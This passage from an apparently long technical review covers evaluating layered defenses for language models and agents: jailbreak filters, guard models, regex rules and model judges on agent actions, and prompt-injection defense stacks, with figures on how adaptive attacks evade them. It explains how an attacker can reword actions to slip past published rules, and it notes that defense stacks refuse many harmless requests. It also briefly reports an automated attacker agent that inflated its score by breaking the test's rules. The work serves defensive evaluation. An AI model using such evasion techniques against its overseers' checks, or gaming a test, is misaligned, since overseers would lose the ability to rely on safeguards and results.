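A calculation from the paper's own figures suggests a simpler explanation for most of the gap. The prediction counts a request as a success for the attacker only if the separate searches against each member all succeeded. Because the attack depends partly on luck, a search can fail against one member when it could have succeeded with another random seed. Each additional member adds another search that might fail this way, and the prediction counts that failure as protection.

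Consider two runs against the undefended model. Each succeeds on 74% of requests, and the runs have a phi of 0.62. By the earlier formula for joint misses, both succeed on

0.74 × 0.74 + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67.

An evaluator who treated these as tests of two defenses would predict that the attack succeeds on 67% of requests against both. Since there are not two defenses, an attacker would still succeed on 74%. Search noise alone therefore produces a gap of about 7 points. The three separate estimates of phi give gaps between 6.6 and 8.4 points, almost exactly the range for the real pairs.

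The statistical tests don't rule this out, because they show only that the gap is too consistent to be an accident of this sample. An estimate that requires two lucky searches will consistently be lower than an estimate that requires one. The no-defense baseline that Alotaibi and Ahmed use for phi is just as necessary here.

The calculation is approximate because the undefended runs were independent, while the searches against defenses started from prompts that an undefended search had found. This could make their results more similar and reduce the noise a little. But the pairs' phis are close to the undefended baseline, so the effect is probably small.

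The noise should be worse with six members, because all six searches have to succeed. In the fitted difficulty model, six undefended runs would all succeed on only about 48% of requests. That model slightly underestimates how well two undefended runs agree, and widening the spread of difficulty to reproduce the phi of 0.62 raises the figure to about 56%. The predicted figure for the six real members was 47.3%, so most of the predicted protection could have appeared with no defenses at all.

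In the attack on the six-member stack, noise alone could have produced a gap of 18 to 26 points. The actual gap was 10, because the assembled stack reduced the attacker's success from 74% to 57.3%. If interaction between the members affected security at all, it may have helped the defender by making it harder to find a prompt that satisfies every member at once.

The pattern is the same on Llama-2, where the six-member stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. Two undefended runs on Llama-2 each succeed on 14.7% of requests, but with a phi of 0.304, both succeed on only about 6%. A prediction that requires six successes in a row is bound to be very low on a target like this, regardless of the safeguards.

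If search noise is the cause, evaluators can improve the prediction by attacking each member several times and counting a request as vulnerable if any run succeeds. More separate tests won't help if interaction is the cause. Repeating the searches would show which explanation is right, and intersecting the results of several undefended runs would show how much noise to expect.

An earlier version of the experiment had the opposite result. Separate attacks gave a predicted success rate of 19% against the six-member stack, but the search against the assembled stack found no prompt that got past all six members, so the measured rate was 0%. Alotaibi and Ahmed concluded at the time that separate tests make a stack look weaker than it is, but added that a failed search doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

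The current version shows why that caution was right. One important change was to the threshold of the token-anomaly filter, which had been set on the same 100 harmless prompts used for testing. When it was set on a separate collection instead, attack success against this filter alone rose from 35% to 64%. Other details also changed, so it isn't clear how much of the reversal comes from the threshold.

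### False refusals

Interaction clearly explains what happened to harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the members 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer. The undefended target refused 8%. With one safeguard, the rate ranged from 8% for either filter to 39% for the refusal-priming prompt, and the guard model's rate was 26%.

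For 60 of the 100 prompts, at least one member refused when tested alone, so a deployer might expect the stack to refuse 60%. It refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no member had refused alone. On OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the individual tests predicted a refusal rate of 90%, and the stack refused 398 of 400 (99.5%).

The likely cause of this gap is that the priming prompt makes the target more likely to refuse and the aggregator then alters the prompt. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Search noise can't explain the gap, because nobody optimized the harmless prompts and the refusal rates were the same in all three replicates. The stack without the guard model still refused 82%, so the extra refusals don't depend on that model.

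Correlation between the members was also a poor guide. Their false refusals overlapped, so the rate predicted from the separate tests was 60%, not the 81% expected if the members were independent. Assembling the members more than canceled the benefit this overlap seemed to offer harmless users.

The guard model alone lets through 3% of attacks from the genetic search and refuses 26% of the harmless prompts. The full stack lets through 2.3% of the attacks and refuses 83% of the harmless prompts. Only nine of 300 attacks succeeded against the guard model alone, so the experiment could hardly have detected a further improvement in security, but the full stack is clearly worse for ordinary users.

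Combining defenses doesn't have to cause this many refusals of harmless prompts. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defenses and looked for ones that preserve the quality of ordinary answers. Their most secure combination, with six defenses, refused only 7.6% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts on two newer models. They used a different set of harmless prompts, so these rates aren't directly comparable with 83%, but choosing defenses for their effect on ordinary users probably reduces refusals a lot.

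### A weaker attacker that beats the best member

Dropping every safeguard except the guard model is much less safe than the genetic search alone suggests. When a language model rewrote the requests, 19% of attempts got past the guard model, compared with 3% for the genetic search, even though the rewriting attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates.

The rewriting attack was less effective than the genetic search against every member except the guard model, as expected from its smaller budget. The guard model differs because it classifies text by its meaning. The genetic search surrounds a request with sentences that the guard model tends to flag as an attempted jailbreak, while the attacking language model rewrites the request itself until the guard model classifies it as harmless.

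At least one of the two attacks beat the guard model on 64 attempts. The rewriting attack alone succeeded on 55 of these and the genetic search alone on 6, so an evaluator who used only the genetic search would have missed most of the successes. The 2.3% figure for the full stack also comes from the genetic search, so it may be far too low for an attacker who rewrites requests.

The evaluator couldn't have foreseen this from separate measurements of phi. Under the genetic search, the guard model makes so few errors that its correlations with the other members are all close to zero. Under the rewriting attack, it lets through about as many requests as the aggregator does. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend reporting diversity for a particular combination of stack, attacker and target, and never for a stack alone.

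The same defense can behave differently around another model. On Vicuna, the perturbation aggregator reduced the success rate of prompts built to beat it from 74% to 60%. On Llama-2, the success rate of the corresponding prompts was 42% without the aggregator and 53% with it. That increase could be due to chance, but it is plausible that the aggregator caused it. The aggregator relies on random changes to the prompt to break an attack and make the model refuse. If the changes instead make the model less likely to refuse, the majority of its answers will be harmful.

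The Llama-2 results also show that a measured undefended success rate can underestimate how vulnerable a model is. The search against the undefended model succeeded on only 15% of requests, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed gave that model the prompts optimized against the aggregator, 42% succeeded. Optimizing against the aggregator had produced better prompts. An evaluator who compared the 15% with the 50% success rate of the search against the aggregator would have greatly overestimated the harm the aggregator does.

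Fixed attacks can make a combination of defenses look much stronger than it is. Luo and Han used the same 100 harmful requests and found large benefits from combining defenses. Llama Guard and another guard model, WildGuard, reduced attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% when each checked answers alone, and by 83.7% together. The combination of six defenses reduced attack success by 97.4% on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. On 200 mostly different requests, it reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

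These results show that a second guard model can add real protection against attackers who rely on known jailbreaks. But Luo and Han chose their five attacks for their success against undefended models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. They also picked the best defenses at each stage separately and warn that defenses at different stages may interact.

### Strong members and larger models

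Phi compares failures, so it is less informative when defenses rarely fail. On Llama-2, the guard model admitted about 1% of attacked requests, and its three pairs of repeated runs had phis of −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. A deployer can learn almost nothing from these numbers about how the guard model fails. The full stack admitted none of the 300 attempts on Llama-2 within this search budget.

All of these results also come from single prompts and two small models that are several years old. Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about longer conversations, larger models or prompt injection.

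Some evidence suggests that diversity is more useful in a modern system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The errors of a probe on the protected model's activations and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also gave better protection than a group of classifiers that used more compute.

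In that case, the more diverse combination was also more secure. The probe caught many of the attacks, unlike Vicuna's probes under the genetic search, so its errors could be used to assess diversity. But the 7,000 exchanges are a fixed collection, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe and the classifier would still fail on different inputs if an attacker optimized against both.

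## Rules and model judges that check agent actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so developers often check each command before it runs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang measured how much the errors of such checks overlap. Nobody optimized the test actions against the checks, so this is a static measurement, unlike most of the measurements on the seven safeguards. The checks in one kind of pair seem to fail almost independently of each other, which is about as good a static result as a defender could hope for.

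### The actions and the checks

Yang used 1,119 labeled actions that an agent might propose. The correct verdict is to block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. Five members judged every action:

- The rule layer consists of 174 regular expressions, which are patterns that the system looks for in the text of the action. It comes from *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier system by the same author that intercepts an agent's tool calls.
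- The four judges are language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

Each member answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which passes the action to a human. The judges didn't see each action's description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that gave away the answer. The provider used the older Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5, but neither version's misses correlated much with those of the rules.

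### Two pairs with similar miss rates

Suppose first that a "review" verdict counts as a catch. Haiku and Opus then each miss 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%), and the rules miss 75 (13.4%). From these rates alone, Opus should do about equally well with either partner:

| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 6 (1.1%) | 29 (5.2%) |
| Rules and Opus | 8 (1.4%) | 7 (1.3%) |

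Of the 59 actions that Opus misses, Haiku catches 30 and the rules catch 52. The rules therefore add more to Opus than Haiku does, even though they are less accurate than Haiku on their own. Conversely, a pack of extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth, but it caught no additional action that any three of the judges had all missed.

Some of the judges' shared misses come from actions that are hard for any judge, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how "review" verdicts are treated and which other members are used to measure difficulty. Because this range is so wide, the unexplained remainder isn't good evidence that the judges share a particular flaw.

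### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. For two members, g is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The formula gives the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack.

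For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.1054, so

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188, so

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.1188) = 4.38 / 2.13 = 2.06.

By this measure, Haiku adds about a third of a layer to Opus, and the rules add a whole one. The figure for the rules depends on very few actions. Haiku has the same miss rate as Opus, but it shares 9 misses with the rules instead of 7, which lowers n to 1.94.

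One might expect n to be 1 when the second member adds nothing, but this is true only if both members have the same miss rate. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the better member, p, so the lowest possible value of n is

floor = ln(p) / ln(g).

For the rules and Opus, the floor is 1.06, so 2.06 is high. Yang also tested a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that misses 85.7% of dangerous actions. Pairing it with a judge that misses 10.5% gives a floor of 1.87, so the pair would seem to be worth nearly two layers even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed. Any value of n should therefore be reported with its floor.

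### When a judge asks for a human

GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 looks excellent. If only a "block" verdict counts, it looks ordinary. Yang lists five conclusions that this choice reversed, although a couple of them are really changes of degree:

| | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
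|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Actions it catches that the other three judges all miss | 21 | 13 |
| Its n with each of the other judges | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges (one collection) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Each time, counting "review" as a catch made the judge that defers most often look better. Those verdicts stop nothing unless a human reads the escalated actions, and then the right figure depends on how often that person approves a dangerous one. If the reviewer wrongly approved half of the 47, GPT-5.5 would let through 5.6%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so every result is reported both with and without "review" counted as a catch.

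The contrast between rules and judges holds under either choice. Under the stricter count, any two judges together amount to 1.22 to 1.44 layers, while the rules and one judge together amount to 1.86 to 2.09.

### Judges from different companies

Buying judges from different companies to get different blind spots gained little in Yang's tests. Under the stricter count, pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four.

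Larger studies also find that models from different companies make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

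More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. On the first leaderboard, having the same maker raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points after controlling for accuracy. A one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Similarity rose with capability even though the study compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers and used a similarity score that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When nine models judged other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the study controlled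 for the judged model's accuracy.

These figures don't directly measure how often two judges both miss a harmful action. Kim and Garg's 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, but a deployer needs to know how often both are wrong. Two judges that wrongly allow an action have made the same mistake by definition.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to the deployer's question. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average phi of 0.391, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

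k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

This number measures how informative a vote is, so it isn't comparable with multiplication-equivalent layers, but it leads to a similar conclusion. On this task, the majority vote of all nine judges was only 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge.

Averages over pairs can also hide failures that every model shares. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 frontier models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and code, the share of questions that all the models got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times the share estimated from pairwise correlations. Choosing among the models' answers cannot help on those questions.

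Even when using a different model family lowers the correlation, the practical benefit may be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using probes that read each model's activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

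This follows from the formula for the joint miss rate. Correlation accounts for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. Those error rates differ so much that joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so choosing two accurate models matters more than choosing two unrelated ones.

Ghanem plausibly suggests that changing companies helps so little because different companies train their models on much of the same public data. Rules that people write don't inherit a model's errors this way. But Ghanem adds that such deterministic checks restore independence only for the types of fault they cover.

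### How much the rules cover

The rules' coverage varies a lot between the three collections of actions that Yang pooled:

| Collection | Dangerous actions | How it relates to the rules | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 129 | The developer tuned the rules on it | 6.2% |
| Independent | 344 | The developer added rules when its actions exposed gaps | 6.1% |
| External | 87 | Mostly cloud, database and network actions that the rules don't target | 52.9% |

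The first two rates overstate how well the rules work, because the rules had already been fitted to those actions. *AgentTrust* acknowledges that the same is true of the 96.7% verdict accuracy it reports on the independent collection. On the external collection, the rules miss more than half of the dangerous actions, even though no attacker chose those actions to evade them.

Yang's figures for the external collection also show how n can mislead. If "review" counts as a catch, they imply that Opus missed one of the 87 dangerous actions and that the rules missed it too, so the rules added nothing to Opus there. Yet n is 1.75, which looks like a strong result but is equal to the floor.

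The rules' errors were less independent on a harder set from another team. Yang ran the members on 598 risky command-line snippets from the RedCode benchmark and used the 558 that three judges had all completed. Under the stricter count, the rules missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Because each member missed most of the snippets, any two were bound to share many misses. Pairs of the rules with a judge fell about halfway between the floor and independence.

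Even on the pooled data, Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent. An equivalence test passes only if the data rule out any sizable dependence, which is a stronger requirement than finding no significant correlation. Yang used the odds ratio, ad/(bc) in the two-by-two table, which is 1 under independence. It is 0.86 for the rules and Opus and 15.2 for Haiku and Opus. Before calculating the equivalence statistics, Yang decided that a pair would pass if its 90% interval lay between 0.5 and 2.

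None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed. The interval is 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5. All four pairs passed a looser test, which required the absolute value of phi to be below 0.30, but Yang discarded that test because the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though their errors clearly overlap. The data show no dependence between the rules and the judges, but each pair had only two to ten joint misses, so some dependence could easily have gone undetected.

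### An attacker who knows the rules

Even if the rules and Opus were independent on all of these actions, an attacker could raise the rules' miss rate above 13.4%. Yang points out that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, and warns deployers not to treat an n near 2 as protection against such an attacker.

Finding such an action probably takes little time or money. The developer has published the code of *AgentTrust*, and its core rule check takes less than a millisecond, so an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a private copy within seconds. The rules always produce the same result for the same text, so a wording that gets past the copy also gets past the original. Attackers can also practice against the models used as judges, but each attempt costs money and leaves a record with the provider.

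Here is what evading the rules would do to the two pairs, assuming that the judges miss the reworded actions as often as before:

| Pair | Joint miss rate on the test set | After the attacker evades every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | 10.5% |

Together, the rules and Opus let through a quarter as many dangerous actions as the two judges on the test set, but twice as many against this attacker. They do better on the test set because the rules catch 52 actions that Opus misses, and the attacker can remove that advantage without fooling Opus any more often. The two pairs would let through equally many dangerous actions if attackers reworded about 42% of their actions.

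The statistic wouldn't reveal the change. When the rules miss everything, their miss rate is 1, so g is √0.105 and

n = ln(0.105) / ln(√0.105) = 2.

This is the value for two perfectly independent layers, although only one layer is working. The floor is also 2, which reveals the problem, but an evaluator would see that floor only after testing actions designed to evade the rules.

The assumption that the judges are unaffected could be wrong in either direction. A reworded command might look more suspicious to a language model, in which case the rules would still help by forcing the attacker into wordings that the judges catch. In Yang's data, actions with encoded or indirect commands were less likely to defeat two judges at once than other actions of similar difficulty, though the test rests on at most three joint misses among the disguised actions. Rewording could also help the attacker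 get past the judges, because the attacker writes the text they read and can optimize it against them too. The guard model in the seven-safeguard stack let through far more requests once another language model rewrote them.

Nobody has run either attack on this stack, so we don't know which pair would do better against a determined attacker. The static results favor the pair of rules and Opus, but an attacker can learn to evade the rules more easily than any other member.

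### Sixty-six variants against prompt injection

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, did include some attacks aimed at whole stacks. The team implemented 13 defenses against prompt injection and tested 66 variants: an undefended agent, each defense alone, and 52 ordered stacks of two to four defenses. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash for tasks such as making payments and sending messages. The attacker planted instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned. Some defenses mark or filter this text, some restrict which tools the agent can use or check its tool calls, and some clean what the tools return.

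The main comparison was static, with every variant facing the same prepared attacks in 240 runs. Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for three of the stacks, using their knowledge of the defenses and the order in which they run. They tried these attacks 100 times on each stack and also on the undefended agent:

| Stack | Prepared attacks | Tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks, no defense |
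|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

The prepared attacks succeeded just 13.3% of the time against the undefended agent, so all three stacks looked nearly perfect against them. The defenses reduced the success rate of the tailored attacks by only 43% to 75%. The differences between the three stacks under tailored attack could easily be due to chance.

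Chen and colleagues also had a language model search for attacks, using feedback from earlier attempts and at most five tries per task. The model beat each stack on one of the eight or ten tasks tried. Many of its attacks looked like ordinary data, such as a changed billing address. The attack that beat the four-defense stack failed when they repeated it without any defenses. It apparently depended on how the defenses had altered the agent's context, so a test of the undefended agent would have missed it.

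The 0% success rate of prepared attacks on the four-defense stack is little evidence that the stack is secure. With these defenses, the agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, and across the 240 attacked runs it never made a tool call that could change anything. Interactions between the defenses caused 30 of its 38 failures on ordinary tasks. In one related case, Spotlighting added its marker to a file number, so the next tool could not find the file. When Chen and colleagues preserved information about where the cleaned text came from, the agent completed 35% of ordinary tasks and the stack still stopped every prepared attack.

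In the static tests, pairs that combined a text defense with a control on tools let through 1.7% of prepared attacks on average, compared with 7.1% for pairs of two text defenses. Most of this difference comes from the strength of the tool controls. TaskShield alone let through only 0.8%, and the mixed pairs improved on their better member by only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the text-only pairs. All three stacks that faced tailored attacks mix mechanisms, so there is no text-only stack to compare them with.

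## How to test a stack against an adaptive attacker

The apparent security of Chen and colleagues' three stacks depended heavily on how hard the evaluators tried to beat them. Researchers who test image classifiers ran into this problem early, and much of the current advice on testing comes from defenses whose designers thought they had tested them well.

### Lessons from image classifiers

A defense is secure only if no attack beats it. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense once they have finished it. Designers should first state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, nobody can properly test the claim that a defense works, because its designer can always reply that a successful attack was outside its scope.

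An attack can also fail because the evaluator made a mistake, so Carlini and colleagues suggest ways to check the attack itself:

- Allowing larger changes to the input should never lower the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should raise it to 100%.
- A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack, because it has the same information and more.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack was stopping too early.
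- A newly invented attack should beat a defense that others have already broken.

The third check would probably have exposed the weak attack in ADP's first evaluation.

Carlini and colleagues also want evaluators to combine the results of different attacks input by input. If one attack works on half of the inputs and another works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every input. For combined defenses, they recommend removing parts to see what each contributes. They warn that a completely ineffective defense could still satisfy their checklist.

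According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses that came with an adaptive test rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the designers of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr's team broke had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. The team recommends attacking the full defense, looking for the one or two parts it depends on, and keeping the attack simple so that its failures are easy to diagnose.

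They also found attacks that optimized the wrong quantity, so that even a perfect optimizer could have failed. This can easily happen with a stack. Suppose two detectors each block any input that scores above 0.5, and the attack minimizes their average score. It will rank an input that scores 0 and 0.8, which the second detector blocks, above one that scores 0.45 and 0.45, which gets past both. Minimizing the higher of the two scores would rank them correctly.

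### What standard attack suites miss

Tailoring an attack takes skill, and evaluators differ in how much they have. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Later evaluators used it on the network with many internal votes. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower accuracy than the designers had reported in all but one or two cases, depending on the version of the suite. For 13 classifiers, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower.

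The suite corrects some common mistakes automatically. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by a large constant doesn't change its answers, but it can make the gradient of the usual loss so small that the computer rounds it to zero. One of the suite's attacks uses a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so the constant cancels out.

AutoAttack is itself a diverse ensemble of four attacks. Its diversity helps because the suite counts an image as beaten if any attack succeeds, so an attack that beats images the others miss always adds to the total.

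Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test, and later cases show that it isn't enough on its own. The network with internal votes, for example, did far better under AutoAttack than under an adaptive attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a related problem with defenses that use a generative model to clean an image before classifying it. Evaluators had overstated the robustness of these defenses by computing faulty gradients and by testing only one random cleaning of each image.

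### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues thought that adaptive testing of language model defenses was worse than the testing of image defenses had been a decade earlier. They took twelve defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each one the attack they expected to work best:

| Approach | Defense | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
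|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
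| | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a rate of 2%, and static attacks on the first two defenses had succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used gradient methods, language models trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a genetic search, and human attackers. Gradient methods work very well against image classifiers but are unreliable for text. The researchers used them only on RPO, where the attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They also ran a competition for the human attackers, with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

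The genetic search and the competition shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the humans, because many people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, an evaluator who had used only the search would have missed successful attacks in almost a third of the scenarios.

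Nasr and colleagues also ran the search on undefended agents. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data they read. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
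|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 0% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so any defense would have looked perfect in that test. PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

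Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defenses add no robustness. The Gemini results support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 scenarios, that difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too, so Spotlighting may only slow the attack down.

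These figures are for single defenses. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several filters combined, but they don't give success rates for combinations. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a layered pipeline stopped every conventional attack on one set of dangerous requests, but that an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time.

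The twelve defenses also don't include a promising kind, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. This kind suits only some tasks. Nasr and colleagues skipped it because planted instructions can't change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a defense that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate was 4.2% for the ordinary attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one, with n = 3. These low rates are encouraging, but an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so the drop must be due to chance or to an adaptation that made the attack worse.

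### Cost and automation

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models, but such evaluation is slow. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 re-evaluation in which rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. Designers can save evaluators most of that time by releasing their code.

Automation may reduce the remaining work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent broke 18 of 24 image defenses written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code.

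A year later, *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents design new attack algorithms. Against a safety classifier released by OpenAI, the best one succeeded on 80% of dangerous requests that the agents had not used in development, compared with 48% for the best of 33 existing methods. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, the best agent-designed methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method. The agents mostly recombined known ideas. Their attacks need white-box access to a single model, so this doesn't yet automate tests of whole stacks. *Claudini* argues that defenses should at least have to survive such attacks.

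Automated attackers need supervision too. Late in one run, an agent began to improve its score by breaking the test's rules and trying many random seeds. These gains did not carry over to new requests. Evaluators should therefore hold back some requests while developing the attack.

Adaptive tests are also hard to standardize, because a good attack on one defense may be useless against another. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable across defenses. Evaluators can still standardize the requests, the number of attempts and the scoring, and let the attack vary.

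### A protocol for a diversity claim

Suppose a developer claims that a stack is more secure because its members fail on different inputs. A fair test of that claim has eight parts:

1. State what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets.
2. Attack the assembled stack.
3. Attack its strongest member with the same budget.
4. Run the same attacks with no defense.
5. Repeat the runs to measure the noise.
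6. Use several families of attack.
7. Plot success against the number of attempts.
8. Measure false refusals.

An invented example shows what can go wrong when evaluators skip a step. A chatbot has a prompt filter and a model that judges requests, and either can block a request. On 1,000 old attacks, the filter and the judge each miss 100, and 10 get past both, so Q is 0. The developer concludes that the chatbot is ten times as secure with both as with the judge alone.

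Evaluators then try to get answers to 100 harmful requests, using a genetic search and a language model that rewrites requests. Both attackers know how the defenses work. The table shows the share of requests that succeed, averaged over three runs, and the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refuses:

| Defense | Search, 30 attempts | Search, 300 attempts | Rewriting, 300 attempts | Either attack, 300 attempts each | Harmless requests refused |
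|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 80% | 62% | 86% | 2% |
| Filter | 50% | 78% | 60% | 84% | 8% |
| Judge | 15% | 40% | 52% | 61% | 6% |
| Filter and judge | 5% | 38% | 50% | 59% | 12% |

### Knowledge, budget and the right comparison

If the evaluators don't state the budget, the developer can correctly quote a success rate of 5% and a critic can correctly quote 59%.

A developer may object that real attackers rarely know the whole design, and secrecy does offer some protection. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model, and full knowledge raised this to 95%. McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component blocked a request, since that information helps attackers. Rate limits and bans also help defenders. It is best to test both cases. The full-knowledge test shows how much protection remains if the design leaks, and a second test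 under realistic limits shows how much the secrecy and the limits add.

The attack on the assembled stack succeeds on 38% of requests, only 2 points below the 40% that get past the judge alone. An evaluator who attacked the filter and the judge separately might multiply 78% by 40%, predict that 31% of requests would get past both, and credit the filter with a 9-point reduction.

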